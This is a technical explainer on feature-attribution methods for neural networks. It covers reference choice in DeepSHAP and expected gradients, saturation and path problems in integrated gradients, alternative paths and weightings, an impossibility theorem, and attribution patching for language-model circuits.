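C₁ + C₂ + … = F(x) − (1/n) × [F(r¹) + … + F(rⁿ)]

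Averaging the references first and computing the scores once would take less computation. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the original DeepSHAP in 2017 as a combination of DeepLIFT and Shapley values, and it used the mean input as its only reference, according to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021). The two procedures can give different scores, for example in the threshold network y = ReLU(x − 10) when the actual input is 12, the output is 2, and the two references are 0 and 20.

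| Reference | Output on the reference | Score of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | −8 |
| Average of the two results | 5 | −3 |
| Mean input, x = 10 | 0 | 2 |

The output of 2 is below the mean output of 5, so the averaged score is negative. Using the mean input as the reference gives a positive score because the network's output on the mean input differs from the mean of its outputs. The two procedures are guaranteed to agree only for linear models.

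*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that averaging the scores over the references gives correct Shapley values when absent features take their values from a set of background inputs, independently of the features that are present. The proof requires exact Shapley values for each reference. DeepLIFT only approximates them, so averaging its scores gives the correct total but not necessarily the Shapley value of each feature.

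Chen and colleagues built this averaging into a new version of DeepSHAP, which they also extended to chains of different models. For example, a bank may feed a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another into its own model. Each company can pass the contributions back through its own model, much as DeepLIFT passes them back through a layer, without revealing the model. They must all use the same references. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) renamed the method Generalized DeepSHAP in the journal version.

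An image experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how averaging over references helps with dark pixels. They explained a network trained on CIFAR10, first with a black reference and then with 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels got little credit with the black reference, even though they were common in the picture, but a large share with the training images. The researchers found a similar bias with integrated gradients. A black reference must give dark pixels little credit, because they barely differ from it. It is harder to judge whether the larger share is the right size, since the researchers could only say that it looked more sensible.

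### Choosing whom to compare with

A set of references also lets the user ask a narrower question. Chen and colleagues explained a network that uses data from a large American health survey to predict whether a person will die within fifteen years. For a 74-year-old man, they first drew references from all participants. Age and sex dominated the scores because many of the references were younger or female. When they drew references from older men only, sex no longer had an effect, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. The man was active, which is more unusual among older men than in the whole population.

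A doctor would probably find the second explanation more useful, since the patient can't change his age or sex. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping people by such fixed characteristics with a clustering algorithm and drawing the references from the person's own group. In their test on older men, these references were much better than references from the general population at identifying features whose removal changed the prediction. But the researchers removed a feature by replacing it with the average value among older men, so the test made the same comparison as the narrower references. The result confirms that the scores are suited to comparing a patient with other older men, but it doesn't show that this is the only useful comparison.

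Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, makes integrated gradients affordable with many references by taking only one gradient per reference. Each sample consists of a random reference r, usually a training example, and a random position α between 0 and 1. The sample's contribution to feature i is

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r))

and the score is the average over all the samples. With 500 references, this takes 500 gradients, whereas integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 25,000. As the number of samples grows, the scores approach the average of the integrated gradients scores, so their total approaches F(x) minus the mean output on the references. Sturmfels and colleagues found that this takes more samples than integrated gradients with a single reference, because both the reference and the position vary at random.

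Averaging can also hide differences between the individual results, and more computation doesn't fix this. In the small network at the start of this section, the averaged scores of −0.5 and 0.5 don't show that each comparison gave all the credit or blame to a single feature. When the references are very different, the separate results are worth looking at before averaging them.

### References along the line

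Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw their references from the straight line between an initial reference and the actual input. They compute integrated gradients from each of these points to the input and average the scores. A gradient at position α counts only for references that lie before α, so the average is a weighted version of integrated gradients. If the references are spread evenly along the line, the weight is α itself:

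(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

This takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients, and the scores add up to F(x) minus the average output along the line.

The choice of the initial reference is no less important with this method. The formula still contains the factor xᵢ − rᵢ, so a black pixel scores zero if the line starts at a black image. The weights also bring back part of the saturation problem, because they are larger near the end of the line, where a saturated network is flat. In the flat network, whose gradient drops to zero halfway along the line, each input scores only 0.125 instead of 0.5, and the total is 0.25 although the output rises by 1. That total is correct by the method's own definition, because the average output along the line is 0.75.

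Kamalov and colleagues emphasise that their scores are less sensitive to noisy gradients. If the noise at each point is independent of the noise elsewhere, and the points are evenly spaced, the weights reduce the variance of a score to a third. They confirmed this by adding random noise to the gradients of three simple functions with three variables each. But the weights also shrink the scores. For the linear function x₁ + x₂ + x₃, each score falls to half its unweighted size, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to about 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the score. Tests on real networks are needed to show whether the method helps when the gradients change along the line.

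### Shuffled sequences in genomics

In regulatory genomics, researchers use networks to find the short DNA patterns that control gene activity. DNA has no obvious equivalent of a black image, because every position in a sequence holds one of four letters. An all-zero reference is not a DNA sequence, and it makes the scores depend on how the network divides its effects between weights and biases.

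Using background frequencies as the reference, as Shrikumar and colleagues did for their simulated DNA, solves this second problem. At each position, the reference is 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. In the example from the section on DeepLIFT's backward pass, one version of a unit has a weight of 6 for C and 5 for the other letters, and an equivalent version has weights of 1 and 0 with a larger bias. The average weight under these frequencies is 5.2 in the first version and 0.2 in the second. Relative to the reference, an A therefore contributes −0.2 to the weighted sum in both versions, and a C contributes 0.8.

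But a blend of four letters is not a DNA sequence either, and a network may respond to it differently than to any real sequence. The shuffled references in the same experiment avoid this problem. Shrikumar and colleagues shuffled the letters of each sequence several times, used each shuffled copy as a reference and averaged the scores. The deeplift developers do the same in their genomics work, according to the package's documentation. Shuffling keeps the sequence's composition but breaks up its patterns, which is what Shrikumar and colleagues' rule for choosing a reference requires.

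A stricter variant, the dinucleotide shuffle, also keeps the number of times each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. ACAGA contains the pairs AC, CA, AG and GA, and so does AGACA. An ordinary shuffle could produce AAACG, which has the same letters but introduces the pair CG. This matters in mammalian DNA, where CG is much rarer than expected from the frequencies of C and G. An ordinary shuffle would therefore tend to produce reference sequences with unusually many CG pairs, a difference unrelated to the patterns in the real sequence.

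Scores computed with shuffled references can't explain an effect of composition. If a network's output depends only on the number of Cs and Gs, every shuffled copy gives the same output as the original, so the scores add up to zero. Individual letters can still have positive or negative scores, which researchers looking for patterns could misread. These researchers usually want to exclude the effect of composition, but anyone who suspects the network relies on it needs a different reference.

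The number of shuffles affects only the random error of the average, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shuffles. A hundred shuffles give about half the error of 25, and you can check whether the important letters stay the same by repeating the calculation with new shuffles. The software must be able to generate separate references for each sequence. DeepExplain uses one reference for all inputs, so the deeplift documentation recommends SHAP's DeepExplainer, to which DeepLIFT's developers added support for separate references. The developers also maintain a modified version of DeepExplainer for genomics researchers who use the scores in TF-MoDISco, a program that searches for recurring patterns.

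## Limits of integrating along a path

Integrated gradients weights every point on the line from the reference to the actual input equally. This equal weighting makes the scores add up to the output change, but much of a score can come from points where the output has stopped changing. Many points on the line are also unlike anything the network saw during training.

### When the output has stopped rising

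Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, cut the line from the reference to the actual input at the point where the output has made 90% of its rise. They integrate over each part separately, which splits every feature's score into a left score and a right score. By completeness, the left scores add up to 90% of the output change and the right scores to 10%.

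A small total doesn't mean that the individual right scores are small, because positive and negative scores can cancel. An example is the network

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 5x₁ − 5x₂) + 4(x₁ − x₂)

with a reference of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 1). The two features are equal everywhere on the line, so the last term is always zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the line and then stays there. On the flat part, the gradient is 4 for x₁ and −4 for x₂.

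| Part of the line | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, α from 0 to 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Right, α from 0.09 to 1 | 3.69 | −3.59 | 0.1 |
| Whole line | 4.5 | −3.5 | 1 |

To see how often this happens, Miglani and colleagues computed both parts for 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They explained the logit of the labelled class in three image classifiers, using 200 steps from a reference of zero. They measured the overall size of the scores as the square root of the sum of their squares, so that positive and negative scores could not cancel. Cosine similarity measures how closely two sets of scores agree.

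| Average over 2,500 images | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the cut (α) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of the right scores relative to the left | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Similarity of left and right scores | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of left scores and full scores | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of right scores and full scores | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

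In Inception-v3, the output made 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the line, but the scores from the rest of the line were about two and a half times as large as those from the first part. When the researchers instead split the line at 99% of the rise, the scores from the later part were still larger in Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, though not in VGG-19. A heatmap from integrated gradients can therefore mainly reflect the part of the line where the output hardly changes.

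Miglani and colleagues explain this by the length of the flat part. The gradient is smaller there than during the rise, but it stays well above zero and adds up over a longer distance. This can't be the whole explanation for VGG-19, where the two parts are about equally long on average. A few images with a very early cut may have pulled up the average ratio.

They then tested whether the left scores alone would give a better explanation. They removed pixels from each image in two orders, highest scores first and lowest scores first, and measured the area between the two resulting output curves. A larger area means a more informative ranking, and an area of zero means the order made no difference.

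| Scores used | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Right only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Whole line | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |

The left scores did 10% to 17% better than the full scores and changed less when slight noise was added to the images. But the right scores were better than nothing, so the flat part still carries some information.

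In the toy network, the scores from the right part of the line describe a real effect. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to −3, and setting x₂ to zero raises it to 5. The Shapley values are 4.5 and −3.5, the same as the scores from DeepLIFT and from the whole line. Someone who kept only the scores from the left part would conclude that x₂ hardly matters. Discarding the flat part helps only if the large opposite scores there are mostly noise, as they seem to be in these image classifiers.

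Explaining the probability instead of the logit can reduce the influence of the flat part. The gradient of a class's probability p includes the gradient of its logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the flat part counts for little if the network is almost certain there. It counts for more if the probability levels off at 0.5, where the factor reaches its maximum of 0.25. Miglani and colleagues therefore advise users to plot the output and the size of the gradient along the line before trusting the scores.

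### Inputs unlike the training data

The points on the line are mixtures of the reference and the actual input. A photograph at half its brightness is still recognisable, but a vector halfway between zero and a word's embedding usually isn't the embedding of any word. Training adjusts a network's outputs on realistic inputs and leaves its behaviour elsewhere largely unconstrained, but integrated gradients still includes the gradients at unrealistic points on the line.

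Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrate the consequences with functions of two features. They explain the output at the fixed point (1, 1) while rotating a small bump in the function's output around the origin. The bump never comes near (1, 1), but the scores from integrated gradients change substantially when it crosses the line from the reference to that point. They call this effect a shadow.

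A shadow can't be detected from the sum of the scores, because the bump adds nothing to the output at either end of the line and only moves credit from one feature to the other. For example, if F = x₁ + x₂, both features score 1 at (1, 1). Suppose we add a round, bell-shaped bump of height 1, centred just beside the middle of the line, on the side where x₁ is larger. At the distance from the line that moves the most credit, the scores become 1.76 and 0.24. A narrower bump can move just as much credit, because less of the line lies inside it but the gradient there is steeper by the same factor.

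DeepLIFT can have this problem too, even though it runs the network only on the reference and the actual input. A wide enough layer of ReLUs can imitate the bump, and in a network with a single layer of ReLUs, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as integrated gradients.

Reveal-IG, a method proposed by Murphy and Shrestha, replaces each point on the line with a cloud of noisy inputs. For photographs, the path starts with pure noise. The centre of the cloud then moves to the image while the noise shrinks, though never to zero. The method attributes the change in the average output over the cloud. A narrow bump has little effect on this average while the cloud is wide, so the shadows are weaker but don't disappear.

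This makes the scores add up to the average output on slightly noisy versions of the image, which can differ from the output on the image itself. The method also needs ten samples at each of 50 steps, or 500 gradients.

The researchers compared Reveal-IG with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, partly with Ancona and colleagues' sensitivity-n test. On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scored clearly higher than integrated gradients, which scored 0.02, and the plain gradient, which scored about zero. Its advantage was smaller in a test that ignored the signs of the scores.

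### Tests on language models

Unrealistic inputs should be a greater problem for text than for photographs, since a sentence whose embeddings are all close to zero means nothing. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients with gradient × input on six small language models. The models had to predict the last word of a story, or of an English translation that followed its German original. The stories came from LAMBADA, a collection in which the last word can be predicted only from the wider context.

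For each of 1,000 passages per task, the researchers removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The researchers measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell and combined the three results into one number. In the main test they removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros, and in a second version by replacing the tokens with padding, a filler token that carries no meaning. Each cell of the table gives the result for integrated gradients, then for gradient × input, and larger numbers are better.

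| Model | Stories, zeros | Translation, zeros | Stories, padding | Translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19, 1.28 | 1.04, 1.04 | 1.36, 1.61 | 1.27, 1.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69, 1.12 | 0.61, 0.77 | 0.77, 1.32 | 0.70, 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71, 1.72 | 1.36, 1.35 | 2.06, 2.06 | 2.08, 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39, 1.39 | 1.12, 1.11 | 1.80, 1.81 | 1.80, 1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69, 1.56 | 0.87, 1.36 | 0.81, 0.80 | 1.02, 1.03 |
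| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50, 1.70 | 1.34, 1.17 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.42, 0.43 |

With zeros, the single gradient was clearly better in six of the twelve comparisons, integrated gradients was clearly better in one, and the other five were practically ties. With padding, the large differences on the Gemma models disappeared, whichever method they had favored. Only the single gradient's advantage on the LLaMA models remained, so much of the apparent difference depends on how one removes a token. Even so, integrated gradients took about twenty times as much computation and hardly ever did better.

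Liu and colleagues attribute this to the start of the path, near the all-zero reference. Language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever they are, a phenomenon known as an attention sink. The researchers found that gradients near the reference were concentrated on the first tokens and large enough to dominate the average. Further along the path, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and". In one example, LLaMA-3.2 predicts that a person is "liberal", and the gradient at the actual input highlights the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients gives so much credit to the start of the sentence that "Columbia" no longer stands out.

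Two details of the test also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. Each number in a token's embedding gets its own score, and the researchers combined these scores by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so positive and negative scores that would cancel in an ordinary sum made a token look important. The researchers also used only 20 steps, the first at α = 0.05. As explained in the discussion of layer normalisation, most of the output change can happen much closer to a zero reference, where evenly spaced steps miss it. The results apply to this common way of using the method, and might be better with more steps or with a real sentence as the reference.

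### A path on which nothing happens

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* raises a different objection, that integrated gradients can miss a feature's influence altogether. For the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), the paper uses a reference of (−1, −1). The ReLU's input rises only from −4 to −2, so the gradient is zero along the whole path and both inputs get a score of zero.

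The scores must add up to zero because the output doesn't change. Under non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added, neither score may be negative, because the output never falls as the features rise from −1 to 0. Both scores must therefore be zero. DeepLIFT gives the same result. Getting a non-zero score here would mean giving up one of these requirements or choosing another reference.

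The paper's remedy includes second derivatives, which measure how a function curves. They don't help in this example because a flat function's second derivatives are also zero. The paper also argues that smooth functions have the same problem where their gradients are tiny. With a softplus in place of the ReLU, the output rises by only about 0.11 along the line, so integrated gradients gives each feature a small score, about 0.054.

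*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* also reports tests on language models in which integrated gradients does badly. In one, the context is an irrelevant piece of a story followed by a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The measure is the science passage's share of the scores minus the story's share. Integrated gradients gets between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, which would mean that it gives the story the larger share.

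The figures for HETA cast doubt on this comparison. By the paper's definition, the scores for a text add up to 1, and HETA's scores are never negative, so its result can't exceed 1. Yet the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10. The paper may have rescaled them without saying so, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

A second test perturbs tokens according to their attribution scores and measures how the model's predictions shift. Integrated gradients is again far behind HETA, but its rank among the older methods varies. Although the paper describes ReAgent as consistently second best, integrated gradients scores higher than ReAgent with GPT-J (1.87 against 1.68) and far lower with LLaMA-3.1 70B (0.13 against 1.55) on a task about long-range connections in a text.

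### Changing the path

If some parts of the straight line give unreliable gradients, one can choose a path that avoids them. Guided Integrated Gradients, which Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the network's gradients to choose its path. At each step, it finds the features whose gradients are currently closest to zero and moves only those towards their actual values, leaving features with large gradients for later. This is meant to avoid regions where the gradient is large and erratic.

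Like integrated gradients, the method is complete and implementation invariant, but it is not linear because its path depends on the network. For example, suppose F = x₁x₂ + x₁, the reference is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and the method moves one feature at a time. At the start, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂ moves first and gets a score of 0. Then x₁ moves and gets a score of 2.

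For the function 2x₂, the scores are 0 and 2. Linearity therefore requires scores of 2 and 2 for the sum, x₁x₂ + x₁ + 2x₂. But at the start, the gradient of the sum is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so x₁ now moves first and the scores are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and 2.5, which is the sum of its scores for the two separate functions.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose a path that depends only on the images. For each colour channel, the difference between the photograph and the reference is a table of numbers, which they write as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest, using the singular value decomposition. The path adds the large patterns first, which in photographs tend to capture broad shapes, and then the small ones, which tend to capture fine texture and noise.

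The patterns enter over overlapping stretches of the path so that it has no jumps. With Kim and colleagues' setting, the largest pattern enters during the first 40% of the path, one half as large enters between 30% and 70%, and the smallest enter during the last 40%.

Since the path doesn't depend on the network, the method keeps linearity as well as completeness and implementation invariance. However, it loses two properties of the straight line, which a "photograph" of four pixels can show. Suppose that the pixels differ from the reference by 7 and 12 in the top row and by 12 and 0 in the bottom row. The two patterns are:

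| Pixel | Larger pattern | Smaller pattern | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 10.24 | −3.24 | 7 |
| Top right | 7.68 | 4.32 | 12 |
| Bottom left | 7.68 | 4.32 | 12 |
| Bottom right | 5.76 | −5.76 | 0 |

The bottom right pixel has the same value in the photograph and the reference, but if the patterns enter one after the other, it rises to 5.76 and then falls back. With the overlap, it still rises to about 3.8. It can therefore get a nonzero score. This could be an advantage when a pixel and its reference are both black, since such pixels otherwise always score zero. But paths on which a pixel's value reverses direction can also produce the unjustified negative scores that non-decreasing positivity excludes.

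The method also loses symmetry preservation in its usual sense. The axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed covers any two interchangeable features with equal values, and the path can treat two such features differently. If the differences are 12 and 12 in the top row and 12 and 5 in the bottom row, the larger pattern alone takes the top left pixel to 13.44 and its right-hand neighbour to 10.08, although both must end at 12. Kim and colleagues do prove that if rotating or reflecting the whole image leaves a network's output unchanged, the scores rotate or reflect with the image.

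To compare the methods, Kim and colleagues added pixels in the order of their scores and recorded the probability of the class, then did the same while removing pixels. The table shows the average probability while adding pixels minus the average while removing them, so higher is better.

| Images | Network | Integrated gradients | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.363 | 0.521 |
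| Pets | VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.653 |
| Pets | InceptionV3 | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.533 |
| Flowers | ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.253 |
| Flowers | VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.259 | 0.322 |
| Flowers | InceptionV3 | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.282 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.378 |

The spectral path beat the straight line in all nine cases, though barely for flowers with VGG16, and the guided path beat the straight line in six. The spectral method took only about 16% more time per image than integrated gradients. It also did well when the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels from CIFAR10 images and trained new networks on what was left. This test is stricter because the new networks can adapt to the damaged images.

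This is good evidence that a different path can rank pixels better, at least in photographs. Kim and colleagues point out that their mathematical argument for the path concerns how well the patterns approximate the image, and doesn't show that the scores describe the network correctly. In a small test on text, the method came close to integrated gradients only when they made the patterns overlap so much that the path was almost straight. Large patterns in a table of word embeddings evidently don't mean the same thing as broad shapes in a picture.

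### Changing the weights

A simpler modification keeps the straight line but gives some of its points more weight than others. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, use the formula

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ g(α) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

where the user chooses the weight g(α). Setting g(α) = α gives the path-sampled method described under the choice of reference. Setting it to 1 before a cut and to 0 after it gives the left scores of Miglani and colleagues.

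With a fixed weight g(α), the method is still linear, implementation invariant and symmetry-preserving, and it gives features without influence a score of zero. But it is no longer complete in general, because the scores are guaranteed to add up to the output change only if g(α) is 1 along the whole line.

In their experiment, Kamalov and colleagues used the weight g(α) = e^α, which rises from 1 at the reference to about 2.72 at the actual input. The average weight is about 1.72, so even for a linear network the scores are about 72% too large. In the flat network, whose output stops rising halfway along the line, each input scores about 0.65 instead of 0.5, so the total is about 1.30, although the output rises by only 1.

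The choice is also hard to reconcile with the ImageNet results, where gradients near the actual input were less informative than those farther from it. Dividing all the weights by 1.72 would correct the scores for a linear network, but gradients near the end of the line would still count for more than those near the beginning.

Kamalov and colleagues applied the method to a network that recognises four stages of dementia in brain scans with 99.8% accuracy on the validation images. They report that the regions highlighted in heatmaps of selected scans match known clinical signs. But they don't compare these heatmaps with those from ordinary integrated gradients, or test whether removing the highlighted regions changes the diagnosis. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the weighting helped.

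### What a complete sum cannot show

One limitation comes from completeness itself, so better paths and weights can't remove it. Suppose a network has one input, x, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 2. The table shows three functions the network might compute.

| Function | y at x = 0 | y at x = 2 | y at x = 2.1 | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
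| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

All three outputs rise by 2, so every complete method gives x a score of 2. But if x increases a little further, the output rises in one case, stays the same in another and falls in the third. Someone who knew only the score could not tell which would happen.

Adding more features doesn't help. If a network adds one of these functions to some function of the other features, a method that is linear and gives irrelevant features a score of zero still gives x a score of 2.

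Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned this observation into a general theorem in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and the Shapley value. It also assumes a moderately rich class of possible networks, roughly meaning that their outputs can bend between the reference and the actual input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, no rule for using the scores to infer how the network behaves near the actual input is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

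Such questions are common in practice. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would improve her chances. A developer may want to know whether a classifier responds to small changes in a background feature that it should ignore. In both cases, the theorem is a reason not to infer the answer from the sign or size of a score.

The theorem describes the worst case. The scores may still be useful for some trained networks, since real networks may bend less than the functions in the proof. The theorem also doesn't address how to divide the output change among the inputs, which is the question complete methods were designed to answer.

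The theorem does not apply to DeepLIFT directly, because DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant, but the examples in the table do. DeepLIFT satisfies summation-to-delta, so it gives x a score of 2 for all three functions. If a network computes its output as a weighted sum of separate smaller networks, the Linear rule adds up their scores as a linear method would. We therefore can't distinguish these cases from DeepLIFT's scores either.

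The plain gradient can distinguish the three functions, since it is 1, 0 and −1 for them at x = 2. The investment example at the beginning showed the same difference between local sensitivity and contribution. For questions about larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the network on suitably altered inputs. Answering the loan applicant's question, for instance, takes only a few forward passes with different incomes.

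### Paths between two real prompts

Path integration has worked better in research on the internal workings of language models. Researchers look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. They usually compare two prompts that differ in a few words, such as the names in a sentence. The most direct test is to replace one activation from the original prompt with the corresponding activation from the altered prompt and measure the change in the output. Testing every connection this way takes a separate forward pass for each one, and a model can have a great many connections.

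Attribution patching, a rediscovery of gradient × input, estimates the effect of each replacement by multiplying a single gradient by the change in the activation, so one prompt serves as the reference for the other. Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to the connections between components. Like any method based on a single gradient, it can miss connections into saturated parts of the model.

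Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average over several points between the two prompts. They tested the resulting circuits by switching off all the other connections and checking whether the model still behaved the same way. The circuits from averaged gradients preserved the behaviour better than those from a single gradient. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, found attribution patching among the best approaches to locating circuits, and the versions with integrated gradients also generally did better than those with one gradient.

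These results were obtained under quite different conditions from the poor ones of Liu and colleagues, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Both ends of the path are meaningful sentences of the same length. Most of their words are identical, so the embeddings of those words don't change along the path, and no point on it resembles an empty text. The researchers also use the scores only to select connections, and then check the selection by running the model. An error in a single score therefore matters less than it would in a heatmap that someone reads as the final explanation.
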